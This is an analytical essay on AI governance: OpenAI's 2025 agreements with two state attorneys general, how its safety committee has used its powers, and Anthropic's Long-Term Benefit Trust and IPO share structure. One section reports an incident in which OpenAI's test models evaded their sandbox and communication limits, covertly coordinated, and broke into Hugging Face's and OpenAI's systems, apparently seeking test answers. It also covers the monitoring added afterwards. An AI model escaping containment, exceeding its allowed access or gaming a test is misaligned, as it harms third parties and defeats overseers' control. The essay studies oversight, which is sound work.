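The campaigners asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write a primary duty to the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. They also wanted either a power for the nonprofit to fire the PBC's directors and executives or another enforcement scheme as strong as the existing one.

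Three days later OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time and could veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. But they still described the directors as having a PBC's usual balancing duty, and mentioned no exception for safety. The letter shows which of the October terms OpenAI had already offered by mid-May.

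### The October agreements

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Delaware issued a statement with similar conditions the next day. Each attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, on the basis of what OpenAI had told them and promised to do. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the following main terms:

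- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
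- The SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. The chair may observe all of the PBC's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, "in the determination of the PBC Board".
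- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.

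For the additional director, California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could be read to exclude a newcomer. Delaware asks only for two directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the PBC's board.

The notice requirement covers corporate changes, not decisions about models. OpenAI doesn't have to tell Bonta before it releases a risky model, or tell him afterwards whether the SSC considered stopping the release. His office can ask about these decisions at the regular meetings, but it would need to know what to ask. The office can also hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review the corporate changes that require notice.

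California also had something to lose from a long fight, because it wanted to keep a large employer. The memorandum opens with several clauses about jobs and tax revenue, and its first term keeps both headquarters in the state. Obsolete noted that OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if the restructuring failed, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

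The table below draws mostly on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove directors; can block actions on safety grounds |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
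| Attorneys general's oversight | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | The nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not promised | Yes, as the PBC's board judges |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

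### Where the terms came from

Some of the terms preserved what OpenAI already did. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published three months before the restructuring plan, the SSC, along with the full board, could already delay a release. The memorandum repeatedly refers to existing practice and takes the SSC's authority from a board document dated September 15, 2024. OpenAI had also already committed to a majority of independent directors.

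These terms still constrained OpenAI more than the earlier arrangements had. In 2024 OpenAI could have rewritten the SSC's powers at any time, and under the December plan the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business. After the agreements, OpenAI had to notify Bonta before materially changing the SSC's powers and needed his consent to end the memorandum. The state could also try to enforce in court what had previously been only company policy.

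The rule that directors consider only the mission when making safety decisions is the term most likely to have resulted from outside pressure. OpenAI's lawyers did not include it in the position they set out on May 15, and it closely resembles what Not For Private Gain had requested three days earlier, including its place in the PBC's certificate. The campaigners had wanted the rule to cover every decision, but the attorneys general obtained it only for safety and security.

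Even here the campaigners' share of the credit is uncertain. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings had tried from the start of her review to keep the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it fair treatment. Her office did not mention the campaigners or the directors' outside businesses in its announcement. Officials have a reason to present a good result as their own work, so this omission is only weak evidence that the letters had no influence.

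OpenAI's thanks to "civic leaders" are not very informative either, because the company had good reason to praise them whatever they said. It had set up a commission of prominent nonprofit advisers in April 2025, about a week after the coalition's petition. Fortune (2025) observed that this could help OpenAI's credibility while it needed Bonta's approval.

The campaigners' defeats help show the limits of what their campaign could achieve. They didn't get the profit caps back, a guarantee that the nonprofit would own artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), or a requirement to give the board its own staff and budget. The coalition's independent charity was never created. OpenAI could concede much more easily on safety governance than on money, because restoring the caps would have threatened the investment that the restructuring was meant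 to secure, while the safety terms had little effect on investors unless the SSC used its powers.

I think the attorneys general's power to sue was essential, and the campaign made it more useful. Both officials are elected, and a public campaign backed by Nobel laureates and former employees made it harder for them to approve the deal without conditions. The campaigners also gave them a detailed account of what nonprofit control would mean under Delaware law. If no one had been able to sue, OpenAI could have ignored the campaigners, as it largely did when they complained about its directors' businesses.

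### Stronger powers in the same hands

Not For Private Gain still thought the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, but it called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. In its view, the most important gain was the nonprofit's power to approve or block safety decisions. In principle, the attorneys general could now step in if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

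Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the agreements "a hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). That description is hard to justify, since Delaware's review lasted more than a year and Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for it. A stronger criticism is that the attorneys general settled for less than the law allowed. Legal experts repeatedly told Obsolete's writer that OpenAI should have had to prove the change would advance its mission. The settlement gave the states continuing oversight without the risk of losing in court, but it also meant that OpenAI did not have to make that case in public.

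The weakest part of the outcome is the overlap between the two boards. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so firing the PBC's directors would have meant firing themselves. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters. To address this, the memorandum provides for annual training on the duties directors owe to each board. The PBC's own chief compliance officer gives the training, with help from outside lawyers.

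The independence requirement is weak for a similar reason. The PBC had eight directors when the deal closed. Altman was an employee, and Obsolete pointed to three others (Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi) whose business ties *The OpenAI Files* had documented four months earlier. If those ties count, only four directors were independent, one short of a majority. The board met the requirement because it could decide for itself that the ties did not compromise anyone's judgement.

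According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Removing a director over the nonprofit's opposition would be hard. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft held roughly 27% when the deal closed, so the vote would fail without its support.

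The deal also gave the nonprofit a new financial incentive. It will receive "significant additional equity" if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would value the company at roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain worried that this might bias the SSC toward releasing models quickly. The rule that committee members consider only the mission should bar them from weighing that reward, but a violation would be extremely hard to prove.

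It would be especially difficult for outsiders. The September 2024 document that defines the SSC's authority was not public when the deal closed, and the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it or to describe the SSC's decisions in the annual report. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to insist on written records, made at the time of each decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. Without such records, officials would have to reconstruct the directors' motives after something had gone wrong.

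### The changes to ChatGPT

The attorneys general were also pressing OpenAI about people its products had already harmed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had coached him on how to kill himself. In September Bonta and Jennings called the recent deaths "unacceptable" in a letter to OpenAI's board that Obsolete quoted. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

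Bonta later said he was encouraged by a conversation with Altman and by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). On October 27, the day he and OpenAI reached their agreement, the company announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. The memorandum requires little on this subject, since it commits OpenAI only to "continue" reducing risks to teenagers and others.

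This change in safety conduct came while two attorneys general could still have blocked a deal that OpenAI badly wanted. The lawsuit and the public reaction to the deaths also gave the company strong reasons to act, so nobody can say how much the officials' threat added. But the attorneys general raised the matter because people had died, and nothing in their letter, as Obsolete quoted it, concerned a conflict of interest.

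## How OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers

The 2025 agreements left OpenAI's strongest safety power with the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee is also the closest available test of whether a change in governance can change how a company handles safety. In 2024 OpenAI took its chief executive off the committee and gave the other members authority over releases. If this change improved safety, OpenAI should have released some models later, or with better safeguards, than it otherwise would have. The public evidence consists mainly of one director's testimony and an accident that the committee may not have anticipated.

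### Two requests for delay

When OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By mid-September, Zico Kolter chaired the committee and it could delay a release.

On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit about how the committee had used this power. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quoted. He said the committee had held up models many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

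These delays count as changes in safety conduct, but the public doesn't know which models the committee held back, for how long or why. A delay would count whether it lasted two days for a missing test result or two months for a new safeguard. The public also doesn't know how many models the committee reviewed, so it is unclear whether two formal requests amount to frequent or rare use of the power.

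If both requests came before October 2025, the attorneys general preserved a practice that already worked, but if they came afterwards, the new rule that committee members consider only the mission may have made them more willing to act.

The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Asking for data could be an effective way to slow a release without a confrontation, but some of those delays may just have been the time any serious review takes.

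Kolter's testimony about an active nonprofit committee helped OpenAI answer Musk's accusation that it was abandoning its nonprofit mission. But he spoke under oath about events that could have been checked against OpenAI's own records, so there is little reason to doubt that the delays happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It intended them to work without internet access and mostly without contact with each other. The models got around both restrictions and spent several days inside Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for answers to the test. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. The models also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

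The timeline below combines the account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed a model using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that they did not have to stop it |
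| July 5 | The security team opened an incident after the models' activity crashed an internal service |
| July 7 | Staff resumed the tests after partial repairs |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the tests, and then to connect their models with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI's summary does not name the people who let the tests continue. It refers to "an internal team", the security team and the leaders responsible for the July 5 response. Those leaders did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May, so they treated the crash as an ordinary security problem, repaired what they could see and carried on.

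OpenAI presents this as a failure to pass on warnings. A structural conflict of interest could still have contributed, if people hesitated to stop a test because stopping would slow the company down. The responders' reasons for their June advice would help show whether this happened, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give them. Someone who cared only about safety might also have been reluctant to stop the tests, because OpenAI uses them to work out what protections a model needs before release.

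#### Whether the committee knew

OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the SSC about the warnings in May and June. The California Department of Justice (2025) memorandum entitles Kolter to the same safety information as the PBC's directors, so it doesn't entitle him to hear about a warning that never reaches them.

The committee probably didn't know about the message board, since even the leaders of the July response were unaware of it. It is less clear whether anyone told the committee's members about the crash or the decision to resume testing. If they knew and raised no objection, they misjudged the risk, and OpenAI may need different members or more expert advice. If they didn't know, better members would not have helped without a rule requiring staff to tell them.

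The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so its general authority includes hacking tests. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC determines whether staff needed the committee's approval to restart one. The contract isn't public, but the memorandum required OpenAI to send a copy to California's attorney general, so his office should be able to find out whether they needed approval.

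Kolter testified about holding models back before their final review, but the break-in involved a research model that was never going to be given a final review. A committee that mainly reviews releases can do that job well and still miss the period when a model is most loosely controlled.

### Pauses and new safeguards

By July 24 OpenAI was telling reporters that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI (2026) made a similar statement on its disclosure page. The summary it published on August 26 described the work of the security firm CrowdStrike and a separate investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, but did not mention the committee.

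OpenAI's response went well beyond the delays Kolter had described. It locked away the model mainly responsible, moved staff to security and safety work, and paused one stage of training for its newest models intended for release. It said this had caused significant costs and delays. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. The company restarted it two days later, according to Not For Private Gain, while some other work waited for security upgrades.

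OpenAI now also requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It had a similar system before July but was not running it on the hacking tests. OpenAI found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The company also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

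These are the most substantial changes in OpenAI's safety conduct in this period. The break-in plainly prompted most of them, though OpenAI also cited the abilities of its next model, Astra. The SSC may have insisted on some of the changes in private. But managers had strong reasons of their own to act after OpenAI's models attacked another company, so the committee's oversight of the review doesn't show that it made managers more cautious.

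OpenAI went further on November 16, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols require a secure on-site workspace and cover the assessors' own conflicts of interest. Outsiders could eventually learn more about OpenAI's safety conduct from these assessments than from anything the committee has published.

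### What the states did

On August 3, fifteen attorneys general sent Altman a letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) telling OpenAI to preserve its records, including any staff complaints about safeguards, and to protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show it could run one safely. OpenAI had begun shutting down the tests two weeks earlier, so the letter can't have caused that decision, though it may have made restarting them harder.

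Alabama signed the letter, but California and Delaware did not. Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California announced a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served a subpoena by early November, a year after it cleared the restructuring.

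Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI held the quarterly meetings with Rob Bonta's office that the 2025 memorandum provided for, or mentioned the earlier warnings at one. As far as outsiders can tell, California got no advance notice of the problem through these meetings and began investigating only after the attack became public.

#### California's lawsuit

On November 16 Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. He called the break-in "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He was in effect alleging that a structural conflict of interest caused the break-in. To prove that, he would need evidence about why people made particular decisions.

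The lawsuit doesn't seem to depend on that proof. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, and press reports do not mention a claim that the company broke the 2025 memorandum. To enforce the memorandum's rule about safety decisions, he would probably have to show that directors had considered something other than the mission. He should find it easier to argue that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. He could also bring such a case against a developer that no charity controls.

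California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Most of these incidents were not successful attacks on other companies, so reading the total as a count of such attacks would overstate the danger. But the gap suggests that officials who can demand answers learn considerably more than people who rely on OpenAI's announcements.

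The complaint also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an experimental model escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this allegation. If it is accurate, either OpenAI did not class the alert among its most severe, or its staff did not follow the 30-minute rule it had published in August.

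Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it surrender profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 80 violations by each of the two defendants would cost $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Unless the judge counted violations very differently, a court order would matter much more. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

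### A part-time committee

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The employees it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations. In September 2026, the Foundation still had no chief executive.

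Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He said that the PBC "is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A committee overseeing research need not do its own research, but his description leaves out the Foundation's job of checking whether the PBC ensures safety.

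The Foundation has an unusually strong right to support from the PBC. Under the California Department of Justice memorandum, the PBC must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement between the two. So if the SSC lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation's directors haven't demanded any. Most of those directors also sit on the PBC's board.

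Of the four committee members OpenAI named in September 2024, all but Kolter also sit on the PBC's board. One of those three, Adam D'Angelo, owns shares in the chip supplier Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published on the first anniversary of the agreements. Cerebras benefits when OpenAI buys more computing power, so a long pause in training could lower the value of his shares. Nobody can judge how serious this conflict is without knowing the size of his holding.

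Committee members have no staff of their own, so they depend on the company's employees to tell them what is going wrong. Some of the people best placed to do so have left. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in. The Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

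Employees seem to regard the SSC as an authority worth appealing to. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They then addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other bodies, warning that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. If they are right, the committee will find it harder to get the information it needs.

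The SSC may have much more support than outsiders realise. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge companies' governance because companies have to publish so little. OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by saying how many people work for the committee.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Days earlier, Not For Private Gain had complained about the missing nonprofit-only director, and OpenAI's deadline for having one was seven weeks away. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks before the announcement.

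The September complaint is the weakest explanation, because recruiting a director normally takes longer than a few days, especially when he has a government job and must arrange to recuse himself there.

The deadline explains why OpenAI needed someone by late October, but not why it chose Christiano. An existing director could have given up a seat on the PBC's board without any need for a search. Instead the Foundation recruited a safety researcher who wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 15% over three years.

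The break-in better explains that choice. OpenAI had just lost control of its own models and had good reason to want a respected critic on the board. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the timing as more like a "PR move" than proactive governance. The incident may also have made Christiano more willing to accept, since he cited recent incidents as evidence that training can produce models that try to escape human control. Even if OpenAI appointed him for the sake of its reputation, he could still be a good overseer.

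The most plausible account is that the 2025 agreements created the need for a new nonprofit-only director and the break-in influenced the choice of director. The Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. Neither its announcement nor Christiano's statement mentioned the other directors' business ties, so the appointment can be credited to the exposure of those ties only to the extent that the exposure contributed to the agreements.

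Christiano joined after OpenAI had paused its training and announced its new safeguards, so he can't have influenced those decisions as a director. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, it is too early to say whether he has made a difference.

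#### Does he satisfy the conditions?

The Foundation now has two directors, Kolter and Christiano, who do not serve on the PBC's board, so Christiano satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's condition. His role as a non-voting observer on that board shouldn't disqualify him, because the agreement containing the condition also gives Kolter observation rights and still treats him as a director of the nonprofit alone.

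California's wording is more awkward because it specifies a "current" director. If that means a director at the time of signing in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and someone who sat on both boards at that time should have left the PBC's board. If it means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, he does count. The second reading fits better with giving OpenAI a year to comply, and even OpenAI's critics seem to accept it. Not For Private Gain left out the word "current" in its summary of the term, and *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that Christiano met the requirement.

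The stricter reading would have separated the boards slightly more. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors originally sat on the PBC's board too. Taking one of them off the PBC's board would have left eight of ten on both. OpenAI instead added Christiano to the Foundation's board, which left nine of eleven on both. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need at least four of the others to vote with them to form a majority, for example to remove a PBC director over a safety dispute.

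### The other conditions and the missing annual report

Before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record on 20 commitments in the agreements. It judged that the company was complying with five, including keeping its headquarters in California and letting the SSC demand safeguards. It presumed that the company was complying with eight more, largely because no public evidence suggested otherwise.

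The group found possible violations of three obligations, all closely connected with conflicts of interest or the committee's ability to act: to consider only the mission in safety decisions, to supply the nonprofit with resources, and to have a majority of independent directors. It based the first finding mainly on OpenAI's safety incidents. But the break-in alone doesn't show that anyone put profit first, because accidents can also happen under directors who care only about the mission. The evidence on resources is a little stronger, but the agreement that governs them is private.

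Christiano's appointment resolved one of the two commitments whose deadlines had not yet passed. The other was the PBC's first public report on its progress toward the mission. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, more than a year after the restructuring closed. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually." The more natural reading is that the report is late, but OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year because the memorandum doesn't name a date.

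No official annual account of the SSC's work exists. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report required by the memorandum to explain when the committee delayed models, what it knew before the Hugging Face break-in, and whether it reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The memorandum requires OpenAI to report only on progress toward the mission, so the company could leave all of this out.

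## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock-market prospectus

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general had the authority over its structure that those of California and Delaware had over OpenAI's. Anthropic created its own check in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but did not publish the agreement that governs it. By 2024 critics were asking for the details, with little success. In 2026 Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public, and securities law required it to explain who controlled the company. Its prospectus showed that the trust had less control over the board than the usual description, "four of seven directors", suggests.

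### How the trust works

Anthropic's founders did not think that becoming a public benefit corporation was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets such a company's directors weigh the public interest against profit, but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to weigh the two well. The founders wanted the trust to provide that accountability and incentive.

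*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement, which the three helped to draft as outside lawyers for Anthropic. The trust has the same stated purpose as the company, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Most trusts instead manage property for particular people. The trustees hold Class T stock, which lets them elect directors. At first they could elect one of five directors, and the number was to rise with time or as Anthropic raised money. By the time of the listing they had a say over four of the seven directors.

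Anthropic picked the first trustees. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing them could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each serves one year at a time. They can request any information they reasonably need, although Anthropic may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' secrets. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that they can also block some important decisions.

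NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to persuade a majority of the board to do it, or replace enough directors to create a majority that would.

When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its managers and investors because they own no shares. This gives them an advantage over directors with stock, since trustees gain nothing when a new model raises the share price. But their terms come up for renewal every year, so a trustee who wants to stay has a reason to avoid fights with the other trustees, and perhaps with the executives they consult.

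#### How others can override it

Under the 2023 design, the trustees and the stockholders could agree to change the trust. The trustees and the directors could also agree to change it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders, and say the required supermajority grows over time.

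The failsafe is the most important term for judging the trust. Trustees who know that stockholders can strip them of their powers will probably hesitate to do anything that costs stockholders a lot of money. How often they hesitate depends on the size of the supermajority required and on who owns the shares, and the lawyers' description included neither detail.

### Requests for the trust agreement

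In 2024 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic kept citing the trust as a reason to believe it would put safety ahead of profit while keeping the terms private. The post argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, though it did not accuse the company of setting up a sham. As far as outsiders knew, the agreement might clearly give the trustees no real power.

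A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, drew on a document that every Delaware corporation must file with the state. The certificate contained the voting thresholds for overriding the trust, but outsiders still did not know who owned how much stock, so they could not tell how many investors it would take to reach those thresholds. The author also worried about a clause that lets large stockholders enforce the trust agreement. Someone independent replied that this was normal under Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke their own rules.

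After that, critics mainly wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement itself and to announce changes promptly. The second request had a practical basis. Two of the first trustees had left, one in December 2023 and the other, Paul Christiano, in April 2024, and the follow-up post complained that the trust had replaced neither of them and had left a board seat empty. (Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.)

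The trust went on to appoint Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025. The trust's chair, Buddy Shah, cited Hastings's business leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's social challenges, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). By July 2026 the four trustees were Bernanke; Shah, who works in global health; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, with a fifth to be added, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Unlike Christiano, none of the four is known mainly for technical work on AI safety.

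The agreement stayed private. Two Harvard legal scholars noted in May 2026 that the full details of the failsafe were not public, and on October 22, when Anthropic was already seeking stock-market investors, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The critics had been asking for more than two years, and Anthropic lost nothing by ignoring them. They got the certificate because Delaware requires companies to file it.

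### What the prospectus revealed

Reporters learned of the founders' plan to keep control before Anthropic published it. On August 18, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company was preparing shares with extra votes for Dario Amodei and the other co-founders. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. At the end of September, Reuters described the plan in detail from a leaked copy of the filing. Anthropic filed it publicly on October 26.

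The founders kept their majority, so ten weeks of publicity did not make Anthropic drop the plan. The publicity might have changed the details. The August report described a class of stock for the founders, while the version Reuters saw gave them one share to vote jointly. But the August report may have left out that detail.

The filing set out five classes of stock. The table combines descriptions from NDTV Profit and from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator thezvi. An S-1 is the form a company uses to register shares for sale.

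| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's charitable fund | None on general matters | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of directors, with one restriction | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Other employees | Special matters only | No |

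Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that the co-founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can control it. The arrangement begins to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain. The Standard reports that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover by new shareholders.

The seven founders each own between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. If Amodei's shares are about 2% of the company, the group owns around 14% and casts just over half the votes. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 2% would be worth $30 billion, about what Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth at the time of the Musk trial. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which would leave each with roughly $6 billion. That weakens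 their personal conflict of interest considerably, but $6 billion is still a large incentive, and a founder who cares about the charities will want the other $24 billion to grow too.

#### The seventh seat

The trust elects three directors on its own. The founders and Class A shareholders elect another three, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who chairs the board. Boston 25 News reported that the trust also nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are expected to control the committee.

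Nasdaq would normally require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's majority. According to The Standard, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She can now help decide who fills the seat on which the trust's majority depends.

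The trustees might be unable to remove Dario Amodei even if they decided he was taking unacceptable risks. They could fill three of the seven board seats with people who agreed, but they would lose the vote four to three if the founders' three directors and the seventh director backed him. They could not replace the seventh director without the consent of a committee that includes Amodei's sister. "They may not be able to remove a majority," Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News.

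The rule also gives the trust some protection. The founders can't remove the seventh director by themselves, so a director who proved more independent than they expected could side with the trust and keep the seat. The choice of that director therefore matters a great deal, and Daniela Amodei has an obvious conflict of interest in making it. Recusal could handle this conflict well, because she would only have to step out of decisions about one seat and no safety expertise would be lost.

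The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a White House official during Donald Trump's first term. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because drug companies have to prove that a product is safe before they can sell it. But neither man is an AI researcher. It is also unclear whether the committee can halt a model's release, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

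#### Suppliers that own shares

The largest deals between Anthropic and its backers are for computing power. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Google and Amazon, which both own large stakes in Anthropic, are due $111 billion and $110 billion of this.

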